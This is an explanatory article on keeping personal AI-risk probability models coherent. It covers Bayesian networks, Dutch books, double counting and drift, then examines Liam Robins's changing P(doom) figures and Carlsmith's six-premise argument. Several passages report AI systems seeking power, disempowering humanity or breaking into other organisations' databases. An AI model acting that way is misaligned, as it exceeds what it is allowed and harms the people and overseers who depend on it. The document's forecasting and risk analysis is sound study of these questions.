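# Keeping large personal risk models coherent as new estimates are added

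## What a risk model is and how it goes wrong as it grows

A personal risk model is a set of linked probabilities that one person keeps about some danger and revises as news arrives. Many people who forecast the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) keep one, in a spreadsheet or only in their heads. How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is too large a question to answer well by intuition, so they split it into smaller questions about when very capable systems will arrive, whether their developers will manage to control them, and how much damage a failure would do. They put a probability on each part and combine the parts by arithmetic to get the headline probability, the figure they built the model to produce.

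A personal risk model grows as the forecaster adds estimates. They might add one about deception after reading a paper on deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and another about regulation after a new law passes. After a few years, the model holds dozens of estimates made on different days, some of them about nearly the same thing. Each estimate can look reasonable on its own even when together they contradict each other or count the same piece of evidence several times.

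### Conditional probability and odds

The links in a risk model are conditional probabilities. The probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that E is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with a randomly chosen American who was alive on January 1, 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died that year, so the probability that this person died is 0.9%. Of the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, 1.36 million died, so the probability of death given old age is 8.2%. The probability of old age given death is much higher, at 57%. If a forecaster records only "0.57" and a year later can't remember which event was the condition, the estimate is unusable.

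Conditional probabilities combine by a weighted average:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

For new evidence, odds are handier than probabilities. The odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false (the encyclopedia entry mostly uses the term "likelihood ratio" for this quantity). The odds form of Bayes' rule joins the two:

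new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

In the mortality example, the odds that the random American died are about 0.0088. Being 75 or older is about ten times as common among those who died (57%) as among those who lived (5.6%), so learning that the person was that old multiplies the odds by that factor, to about 0.089. Dividing 0.089 by 1.089 converts the odds back into a probability, which is again 8.2%.

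### A model with three nodes

Here is a risk model about as small as one can be. The numbers are invented.

- A: transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives by 2040. Its probability is 0.6.
- M: the leading AI system is seriously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its probability is 0.3 given A and 0 otherwise.
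- C: AI causes a catastrophe. Its probability is 0.2 given M, 0.01 given A without M, and 0 without A.

Each of these statements is a node, which is an uncertain statement or quantity with a probability attached. A node's parents are the nodes whose values directly affect its probability. A is the parent of M, and both A and M are parents of C. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each parent to each of its children. A node's probability table lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A Bayesian network is a set of nodes, each with its table, joined by arrows that never lead from a node back to itself.

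The headline probability comes from applying the weighted average twice, over M and then over A:

P(C) = 0.6 × (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.6 × 0.067 = 4.02%

The zeros are a simplification that limits the model to AI that arrives by 2040. When somebody quotes the 4.02% alone, readers can easily forget that it excludes a catastrophe from a system that first appears in, say, 2045.

Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the joint distribution, which is the probability of each combination of values across all the nodes. Five combinations have a probability above zero.

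| Transformative AI by 2040 | Misaligned leading system | Catastrophe | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 3.60% |
| yes | yes | no | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 14.40% |
| yes | no | yes | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.01 | 0.42% |
| yes | no | no | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.99 | 41.58% |
| no | no | no | 0.4 | 40.00% |

Anyone can use this table to work out any other probability involving the three statements. The overall probability of a misaligned leading system is 18%. If a catastrophe happens, the probability that the leading system was misaligned is 3.60 divided by 4.02, or about 90%. The forecaster is committed to both numbers despite never having estimated either.

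The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how new evidence changes the model. Suppose a laboratory publishes a test result that, given A, is twice as likely if M is true as if M is false, and that has no bearing on A or on the table for C. The odds of M given A double from 3/7 to 6/7, which is a probability of 46%, and the headline probability rises from 4.02% to 5.86%.

### Why a network cannot contradict itself

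Each row of the table above is a product with one factor per node, and the same holds for Bayesian networks of any size. The joint distribution factors into the probability of each node's value given the values of its parents. For the three-node model:

P(A, M, C) = P(A) × P(M | A) × P(C | A, M)

Charniak (1991), in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, derives this in two steps. He first orders the nodes so that parents always come before their children. The joint probability of any set of statements equals the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. He then uses the network's independence assumptions to shorten the conditions. Once the values of a node's parents are known, the other earlier nodes give no further information about it and can be dropped.

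In Charniak's example, someone coming home wonders whether the family is out. The family puts the dog in the yard when everyone leaves or when the dog has bowel trouble, and a dog in the yard probably means audible barking. The family's absence makes barking more likely only because it makes the dog more likely to be in the yard. Someone who knows the dog is in the yard learns nothing more about the barking from knowing whether the family is out, so barking needs only one parent in the network. With an outdoor light as the fifth node, the network takes 10 numbers, while an unrestricted joint distribution would take 31. Charniak then connects a copy of the network to the original, and the resulting ten nodes take 21 numbers instead of 1,023.

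In general, n yes-or-no statements need 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which for thirty statements is more than a billion. A textbook chapter, *The Bayesian Network Representation*, adds that nobody could supply these numbers, however patient, because they are tiny and belong to combinations of events that people cannot sensibly contemplate. A network of thirty nodes with at most three parents each needs no more than 240. The saving comes entirely from missing arrows. The three-node model has an arrow between every pair of nodes, so it saves nothing. Its tables have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 entries, the same as 2³ − 1, and it looks smaller only because some entries are zero or can never come into play. Each missing arrow in a larger model is a claim about the world that could be false.

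A set of probabilities is coherent if some single joint distribution could produce them all. A fully specified network meets this condition by construction, because its products are never negative and always add up to 1. When the products are added over C with A and M fixed, the entries for "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" sum to 1, so C drops out of the calculation. M and then A drop out in the same way. The forecaster only has to make sure that each line of each table sums to 1. Darwiche (2010), in *Bayesian networks*, describes this property as guaranteed consistency and completeness, meaning that exactly one joint distribution fits the tables and the independence assumptions, and it assigns a probability to every event that the nodes can express. Coherence does not depend on where the numbers come from. A network built by reflecting on one's own knowledge is as coherent as one built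 from hospital records, although Darwiche calls reflection the least systematic of three ways to build a network.

### Numbers chosen one at a time

Most people write a list instead of filling in tables. They add a probability whenever a question seems important, and nothing guarantees that the probabilities in the list are consistent. Charniak gives three that look plausible: P(a | b) = 0.7, P(b | a) = 0.3 and P(b) = 0.5. The first and third make the probability of a and b together 0.35. The second makes it 0.3 × P(a). For both to hold, P(a) would have to be about 1.17, but a probability can't exceed 1. PROSPECTOR, an early expert system for mineral exploration, needed special-purpose techniques to handle such conflicts.

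Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, trace incoherence to two sources. The first is that some probabilities fix others. For example, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy". The second is that some probabilities only limit others. The probability of warmth plus the probability of rain, minus the probability of both, cannot exceed 1, even if nobody has asked about "warm or rainy". Hess and Levine also note that people can hold incoherent beliefs without being aware of it, which is unsurprising given how hard the incoherence is to see in Charniak's three numbers. The first source is the main danger for a growing risk model. Once the three tables above are complete, they fix the probability of M at 18%, but a forecaster who later adds M by intuition will probably write 15% or 25%, which would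 make the model incoherent.

The standard test for incoherence, from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, uses bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets at a forecaster's stated probabilities that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. By de Finetti's theorem, probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this theorem to test AI forecasters. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives an example with two bets. Someone who assigns 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Together the tickets cost $1.02 and pay exactly $1, so the buyer loses 2 cents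 either way.

The encyclopedia's full-length entry on the subject, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, acknowledges that the loss is certain only if somebody places and settles the bets. A forecaster can decline to bet, and would be certain to gain if a bettor took the opposite sides. This suggests that a Dutch book is better treated as a symptom of conflicting numbers than as a financial threat.

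Hess and Levine report a result by Predd and colleagues that gives people who don't bet a more direct reason to care about coherence. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Under any such rule, an incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent correction that scores better no matter which events occur. One proper rule is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. Whether a statement is true or false, forecasts of 0.51 for it and 0.51 for its negation score 0.2501, and correcting both to 0.50 lowers the score to 0.2500.

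A coherent forecaster isn't necessarily a good one, because coherence rules out some combinations of numbers but can't identify the right one among the rest. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is sure every stock price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. In the three-node model, a forecaster could set every entry for A, M and C to 1, or every entry to 0, and no bettor could construct a Dutch book against either version.

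Andrews and Sarkar measure a risk model's incoherence by the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee, which they compute with a linear programme. Adding events to the model can raise this figure or leave it unchanged but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new events. A contradiction between two old estimates therefore remains until someone changes one of them.

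### Double counting, hidden inconsistency and drift

Growing models fail in three main ways, and coherence protects against only one of them.

Double counting means updating an estimate more than once on the same evidence. If the forecaster reads about the test result described above, first in a paper and then in a news story, and applies the Bayes factor of 2 each time, the headline probability ends at 7.80% instead of the correct 5.86%.

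A hidden inconsistency is a conflict between estimates that goes unnoticed because nobody has done the calculation that would reveal it. For example, a forecaster might hold all the estimates in the three-node model, which imply a 4.02% probability of catastrophe, but tell an interviewer that the probability is 10%.

Drift is a change in an estimate that comes from altered definitions, structure or habits rather than from evidence. Suppose the forecaster has been using "catastrophe" to mean mass death, then starts to include a permanent loss of political freedom and raises the probability of C given M from 0.2 to 0.3 to match. The headline probability rises from 4.02% to 5.82%, though nothing has happened in the world.

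A fully specified network rules out hidden inconsistency among the numbers inside it. But forecasters also produce many numbers outside the network, such as the 10% in the interview, so this guarantee covers everything they quote only as long as they take every figure from the network.

A coherent network can still double count evidence. If the paper and the news story each have a node whose only parent is M, the network treats the two reports as independent once the truth about M is known, and multiplies their Bayes factors. Naive Bayes, a method for sorting texts into classes, relies on the same assumption. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the method multiplies the probabilities of a document's words as if each word were independent of the rest within a class. But a reviewer who writes "great" three times has not given three independent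 pieces of praise. Jurafsky and Martin report that counting each word only once per document often works better for judging whether a review is favourable.

The two-report network has valid tables and a joint distribution that sums to 1, but it is missing a node. Both reports come from one test, which is a shared cause, meaning a node that influences two or more others and so makes them dependent. If the network includes the test as the parent of both reports, a news story that merely retells the paper has a Bayes factor of 1 once the paper is known, so it changes no probabilities. Double counting can also happen without extra nodes. A forecaster who raises the probability of M because of one alarming result, and then raises the probability of C given M because of the same general alarm, has counted the result twice, even though all three tables remain coherent.

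Drift goes undetected for a different reason. Coherence is a property of one set of probabilities at one time, so checking for it cannot reveal drift, which is a change between two versions of a model. The model is coherent with the narrow definition of catastrophe, which gives 4.02%, and with the wide one, which gives 5.82%. The second figure is almost the same as the 5.86% that followed from real evidence about misalignment. A reader who sees only that the headline probability rose by 1.8 percentage points cannot tell whether the definition or the evidence changed. Neither can the forecaster a year later, without a record of what each node meant at the time and why each entry changed.

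## One forecaster's probability of AI catastrophe, from 2.76% to 17.42%

In the blog post *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, published his probability that AI will doom humanity and every number behind it. Eleven days later he revised the figure to 3.38%. It rose to about 8% during a recorded debate soon afterwards, and reached 17.42% in August 2026, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). Anyone can use his published inputs to recompute these figures and see how much of the sixfold rise came from events and how much from a change of method.

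### Eleven claims and a baseline

The structure comes from Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk and puts the chance of doom at roughly 50%. His "Doom Train" is a list of eleven claims, and anyone who rejects the case for doom has to accept at least one of them. Robins estimated the probability that each claim is true. In the list, AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) is one far beyond human level. "Soon" means by 2040. "Superalignment" means getting a superintelligent system to do what its creators want.

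| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 5. We have a safe AI development process | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 6. AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | same as 5 | same as 5 | same as 5 |
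| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 8. Superalignment is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9. Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned ASI will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 11. AI doomerism is bad epistemology | none | none | none |
| **Baseline probability of doom** | **30.63%** | **37.5%** | **42.22%** |

He drew the calculation as a flowchart. With c₁ for the probability of claim 1 and so on, the following formula reproduces all three baselines to within about 0.01 percentage points:

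a = (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

b = a(1 − c₃)(1 − c₄)(1 − c₇)(1 − c₈)

baseline = b(1 − c₅)(1 − c₁₀) + (a − b)(1 − c₉)

Here a is the probability that superintelligence arrives, and b is the probability that it arrives and is dangerous, meaning that none of claims 3, 4, 7 and 8 holds. There are two routes to doom. In the first, nobody stops the dangerous system and it doesn't spare humanity. In the second, the system is harmless or under control, but things go badly anyway, for example through a permanent dictatorship. With the first set of numbers, a is 0.842 and b is 0.233, and the first route contributes 18.5% and the second 12.2%. Two-fifths of the first baseline therefore depended on claim 9, and Robins admitted he had based his 80% for that claim only on vibes.

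The jump from 30.63% to 37.5% came from claim 7. Robins had added up the probabilities of three reasons an AI might not try to take over: it has no goals of its own (2%), its goals match human ones by default (40%), or its goals don't require expansion (8%). After reading a paper by the AI company Anthropic on misaligned behaviour in AI agents, he cut the 40% to 15%.

The list also made double counting easy, and he avoided it in one place. He took claim 5 to mean that people would spot a misaligned AGI and stop it in time, decided that claim 6 meant the same thing, and gave claim 6 no separate number. Entering the 20% twice would have made the first baseline 26.9%. In the 2026 version, entering the 30% twice would have reduced 42.22% to 32.3%.

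In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, the debate released in July 2025, Shapira asked about claims 7 and 8, which also looked like duplicates because both concern alignment. Robins replied that claim 7 covers systems that nobody makes a concentrated effort to align, and claim 8 covers whether such an effort would succeed where the default had failed. Claim 8 is therefore a conditional probability, so multiplying is legitimate. Shapira also warned that Robins's claims are too imprecise to multiply as if they were independent. But multiplying doesn't require independence if each probability is conditional on the earlier claims having failed. Robins states a condition for some claims, such as 5 and 9, but not for others, such as 4.

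### Three factors on the wrong scale

To the baseline Robins applied three "Bayes factors" for considerations outside the list. The failure of all past predictions of doom got 0.75. The low estimates of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, got 0.2. The apparent calm of AI developers and senior officials got 0.6. Together they come to 0.09:

30.63% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%

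The same factors turned the 37.5% baseline into 3.38%.

He had multiplied a probability by the Bayes factor of 0.09, but Bayes factors multiply odds. A probability of 30.63% is odds of 0.4415, and multiplying those by 0.09 gives 0.0397, or a probability of 3.82%. For the 37.5% baseline, odds of 0.6 become 0.054, or 5.12%. The published figures were 28% and 34% too low.

The error from multiplying probabilities instead of odds grows with the baseline. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, posting as Jason, noticed that the factors confined the answer to between 0% and 9%, whatever someone thought of the eleven claims. That ceiling exists only because of the error, since the same factors applied to odds would turn a baseline of 99% into 90%. Multiplying probabilities can even produce impossible results. For example, a factor of 3 would turn 37.5% into 112.5%.

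Shapira explained the correct rule during the debate, and Robins seemed to accept it. But when Robins later softened his factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, he still multiplied the probability by them and got 8%. Multiplying the odds would have given nearly 12%.

### Other people's opinions as evidence

The factors would be doubtful even if the arithmetic were correct. A factor of 0.2 means the superforecasters would be five times likelier to give their low estimate in a safe world than in a doomed one. There is no data from doomed worlds to check this against, so the factor has to be a judgement about how well these forecasters can detect this sort of danger. If they would be equally sceptical in both worlds, the factor is 1.

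A fixed factor also ignores the estimates the forecasters gave. Robins, for example, cited an estimate of 0.12%. Someone whose own estimate was 0.05% should presumably raise it after hearing that, but a factor of 0.2 would lower it to 0.01%.

The 0.12% figure poorly represents superforecaster opinion anyway. It comes from a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, because the two groups strongly disagreed. Over the eight-week study, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. People chosen for their low estimates would probably have given low estimates in either kind of world, so this finding has a Bayes factor close to 1. Jeroen Willems made the point about selection in a comment under the original post.

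Shapira attacked the historical factor in a similar way. If humanity were to go extinct in 2027, people before then would still observe that humanity had never gone extinct, just as they would in a world that survives. Robins conceded that his reasoning had not been properly Bayesian, but raised the factor only from 0.75 to 0.8.

Multiplying the three factors also treats them as independent evidence, which they probably aren't. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the historical factor expresses much the same assumption. Superforecasters can also see that AI companies are pressing ahead. If they had already taken full account of both considerations, only the factor of 0.2 would remain, and the 37.5% baseline would fall to 10.7% instead of 5.12%. The forecasters' opinion overlaps with the baseline too. Hadshar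 wrote up the AI results of a 2022 forecasting tournament with its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. She reports that participants argued about when advanced AI would arrive and whether it would be misaligned. Robins had already judged those questions under claims 1 and 7.

Jason also suspected that Robins might have picked different factors if the baseline had come out differently. Robins had said that he believed the answer was between 1% and 5% before he started writing, and that readers should be wary when an analysis matches its author's prior view. In the debate he explained that his intuition was 3% because he had already been thinking along the lines of the factors. It counts in his favour that he left the factors unchanged when the baseline rose to 37.5%, and let the result rise with it. But all three factors lowered the estimate, and in 2026 Robins recalled that he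 had reduced the baseline because it "seemed far too high". A forecaster can avoid this suspicion by writing down the factors before calculating the baseline.

### What changed in 2026

Robins kept the flowchart in 2026 but changed three of its inputs. He lowered his estimate for claim 1 after a year of progress in AI agents and in mathematics. He lowered claim 4 because more intelligent systems had still done things they admitted were wrong, such as breaking into other organisations' databases, though he called this evidence fairly weak. He raised claim 5 because a series of alarming but non-catastrophic incidents had got the attention of companies and governments, which suggested that the dangers would emerge gradually enough for people to respond. Starting from the 2025 numbers, the changes to claims 1 and 4 would each add 4.4 percentage points alone, and the change to claim 5 would subtract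 3.5. The baseline rose by only 4.7 points because the changes partly cancel each other.

He dropped two of the three factors. He now thought he had drawn the wrong comparison from the historical record. Most prophets of doom knew little about the science they warned of, whereas leading AI researchers are warning about their own field. The only similar case he could think of was nuclear weapons. He also accepted the argument that nobody survives to record an extinction. That argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to the mass famine and global totalitarianism on his 2025 list of failed predictions, because people would have survived to record those.

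He called his old argument about insiders "incredibly politically naive". Developers might continue because they think the gamble is worth it or because none of them can stop alone, and officials might stay silent out of ignorance or fear for their careers. The silence had also ended in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help pace development.

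He kept the superforecasters, with a newer estimate of 0.88% and a different way of using it. He wrote that Bayes' theorem alone does not settle how far to defer to somebody you partly trust, and took a weighted average instead:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

### Choosing a weight and a scale

This average makes sense if there is a 60% chance that the superforecasters have the right picture and a 40% chance that Robins does. The superforecasters' estimate is so small that its exact size hardly matters. It adds about half a percentage point, and an estimate of zero would have given an average of 16.89%. The average depends far more on the weights. Giving the superforecasters a weight of 80% would lower it to 9.15%, and giving them 40% would raise it to 25.7%.

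Robins called the 60% largely arbitrary and noted that he could have made the adjustment on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the two odds with the same weights gives 4.9%, less than a third of his headline probability. A logarithmic average gives a very low estimate great influence, which is reasonable if the forecasters have earned such confidence on this kind of question. Robins doubted that the superforecasters had. Their track record comes from short-term questions that get settled, and they had given only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. He worried that they might be wrong about AI in general, and the linear average suits that worry better.

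There is little evidence for choosing the weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. Hadshar notes limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to long-range questions or to technical fields like AI. This gives Robins little reason to defer to superforecasters and give the experts no separate weight. The experts' median in the tournament for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 5%, and using that in place of 0.88% raises his average to 19.9%.

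Averaging only the headline probability also leaves the model's other numbers unchanged. The flowchart still gives 32.9% for the first route to doom, nearly twice the 17.42% that Robins now assigns to doom by any route. To make the other numbers consistent with the 17.42%, he would need the superforecasters' probabilities for the eleven claims, which he doesn't have. So he has two models, and he sensibly labels the 42.22% his "inside view" and the 17.42% his "all-things-considered" probability. Anyone who quotes numbers from both together introduces an inconsistency that is easy to miss.

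### Three events and three deadlines

The estimates in these calculations do not refer to the same thing.

| Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Robins, 2.76% | AI dooms humanity | 2040 |
| Robins, 42.22% | AI dooms humanity | 2050 |
| Sceptics, 0.12% | AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse | 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 0.88% | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 |

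The two deadlines for doom come from essentially the same calculation. In 2025 Robins described the result as the chance of doom by 2040. In 2026 he compared it with other forecasts for 2050, although claim 1 was still about AGI by 2040.

Doom is also a broader event than the others. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who took part in the 2023 study, commented under the 2025 post that he put the probability of doom at 20–30% but of literal extinction below 5%, because he counts as doom futures in which people survive but have no power over what happens to them. The second route in Robins's flowchart, which contributes 9.3 percentage points of the 42.22%, includes such futures. Even so, Robins's 2025 conclusion presented the 2.76% as the chance that everybody would be dead within 15 years.

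Most of the superforecasters' apparent sevenfold increase in worry between the two posts comes from the change of question. The 0.88% is from a May and June 2026 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had already put the death of 10% of humanity by 2050 at 0.73%, so the like-for-like increase is about a fifth.

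The effect of the mismatch depends on the scale used for averaging. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.03% probability to extinction from AI by 2050. With that figure, the linear average is still 16.91%, but the logarithmic average drops from 4.9% to under 0.7%, so a forecaster who averages logarithms has to be very strict about matching events.

### Splitting the rise into inputs and structure

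To separate the new inputs from the new structure, one can run each set of inputs through each method.

| | Old structure: multiply by 0.09 | New structure: 60% weight on 0.88% |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 baseline, 37.54% | 3.38% | 15.54% |
| August 2026 baseline, 42.22% | 3.80% | 17.42% |

The total rise from 3.38% is 14.04 percentage points. If the inputs change first, they account for 0.42 points and the structure for 13.62. If the structure changes first, it accounts for 12.17 points and the inputs for 1.87. The inputs' share is 3% or 13%, depending on the order, and neither order is the correct one. Averaging the two gives the inputs a share of 8%. The new inputs have more effect under the new structure because it passes on 40% of any change in the baseline, while the old one passed on 9%. The order matters less when the change is measured in odds. The new inputs multiply the odds by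 1.13 or 1.15, while both changes together multiply them by about six. These results agree with Robins, who told his readers that most of the increase came from changing his model.

The structural part can be split into three steps. Multiplying a probability by 0.2 is the same as averaging it with forecasters who say zero and giving them 80% of the weight, and Robins describes his old factor as a weight of 80%. Removing the historical and insider factors raises the probability from 3.80% to 8.44%. Replacing the implied zero with 0.88% raises it to 9.15%, and cutting the weight from 80% to 60% then raises it to 17.42%. The last step is the largest, at 8.27 points, and it changes a weight that Robins calls largely arbitrary.

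New evidence changed the model's structure as well as its inputs. The employees' statement and the Olympiad result both came after June 2025 and entered through the structure. Some of the evidence may have been counted twice. The AI break-ins helped to lower claim 4, and Robins mentions them again in his case for dropping the insider factor, since the companies' alarm was partly a reaction to those incidents. Other parts of the change, such as rejecting the old factors as bad reasoning, required no new evidence and could have happened in 2025. His four published or stated figures have all moved in the same direction, which can be a sign of revising too slowly, but four figures are too few to test for this.

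Robins gave his readers the old and new baselines and explained each change. He left out one useful figure, 3.80%, which is the result of putting the new inputs through the old method. It takes one multiplication to calculate, and it would have shown how little his new answers to the eleven claims changed the estimate before he changed the method.

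## Carlsmith's six-step argument rebuilt as a network

The best-known calculation of this kind is older than Robins's and has only six steps. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published it in April 2021 in a report on the danger of power-seeking AI systems. He put the probability that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, where an existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's future could realistically go. Others have since turned the six steps into a simulation, a Bayesian network and one part of a larger model, with headline probabilities from 1.6% to nearly 10%.

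### Six premises and their product

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. They make plans to achieve objectives, and they have strategic awareness, meaning they accurately understand what they could gain from power over people.

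| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
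| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises, such as a takeover by systems that don't meet the APS definition.

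In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new values for the premises, so the published ones still multiply to 5.1%, and a reader can't tell which judgements changed. Small changes would have been enough, since raising each of the first five probabilities by a seventh (from 65% to 74%, or from 40% to 46%) brings the product to 10%.

### Why each step assumes the earlier ones

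As with Robins's list, multiplying is valid here because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The 40% for premise 5 applies to a world in which people have built APS systems, alignment has proved hard, and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The overall probability that the world reaches that point and people then lose power is 5.4%. Multiplying the overall probabilities in the last column would instead give 0.0026%, or about 1 in 38,000. That would count the doubt about premise 1 six times and the doubt about premise 2 five times.

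Rewording an argument also changes the conditions on its estimates. In an appendix, Carlsmith compressed his six premises into three: APS systems become feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build (35%), and misaligned ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). The product is 4.55%, which he rounded to 5%, as before. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three, so the shorter version can't be less probable than the longer one, which comes to 5.14%. The two sets of numbers are therefore inconsistent with each other. The conflict is tiny, and raising the 20% to 23% would remove it. Carlsmith had warned that small differences were noise.

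### The multiple stage fallacy

Some critics think long chains push estimates down even when the arithmetic is right. The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* during the 2016 US primaries. The statistician Nate Silver had listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, given him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump cleared four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two. Prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

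Yudkowsky blames three habits. People fail to condition properly on the earlier stages, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than living through one. They overlook other possible routes to the outcome. They also favour middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

All three could affect Carlsmith's estimate. At a workshop on his argument, for instance, participants found that the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 fit some takeovers poorly. A system that gained power quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, might never do that much visible harm.

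One failed forecast, picked after the fact, is weak evidence that chained estimates are usually too low. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were all conditional and that he had looked for other ways it could work and found them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy.

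A reader then explained why conditioning is hard even for someone who is trying to do it. Kaufman's numbers gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Kaufman would have had to account for that possibility in some thirty separate probabilities. In a network, the industry's success would be a shared cause of both outcomes, but his list had no entry for it.

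Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky expects AI to end in disaster by default, objected to Carlsmith's choice of steps. He thinks there are many ways to fail, whereas survival requires a long list of things to go right. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a similar complaint, that the report focuses on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe when it should focus on how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

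Framing the argument around safety instead of catastrophe doesn't change the result if the underlying probabilities stay the same. Carlsmith rewrote his premises as ways for things to go well and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But the framing can affect which numbers people choose. Someone who answers 50% to every question will get a risk of 1.6% if all six steps are necessary for catastrophe, and 98.4% if all six are necessary for safety.

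Carlsmith pointed out that leaving steps out, whether by using a short argument or by guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions have to hold. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* adds that listing alternative routes can make the total too high. If ten mutually exclusive routes to disaster each have a true probability of 2%, the total is 20%, but a forecaster who gives each one 5% because they are reluctant to go lower will report 50%. It seems sensible to estimate the risk both as a series of conditions and as a list of routes, and to treat a large gap between the results as a sign that some of the numbers need work.

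### Froolow's 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI risk. An entrant posting as Froolow ran Carlsmith's six steps with a range of people's answers. Each run took a value for each step from that range and multiplied the six values into a synthetic forecast of the risk. Of these forecasts, 33.2% were below 1% and 7.6% were above 35%. Froolow summarised them by their geometric mean of odds, which was 1.6%. This is the same logarithmic average that gave 4.9% for Robins's numbers. The ordinary mean of the forecasts was 9.65%.

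A commenter who worked for the FTX Foundation argued for using the ordinary mean, because the prize asked for probabilities that someone could bet on. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, with both equally plausible. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, so the bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%. The ordinary mean is 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, so someone who relied on it would turn the bet down. But a person who took many such bets would, on average, win a quarter of them and gain $5 per bet.

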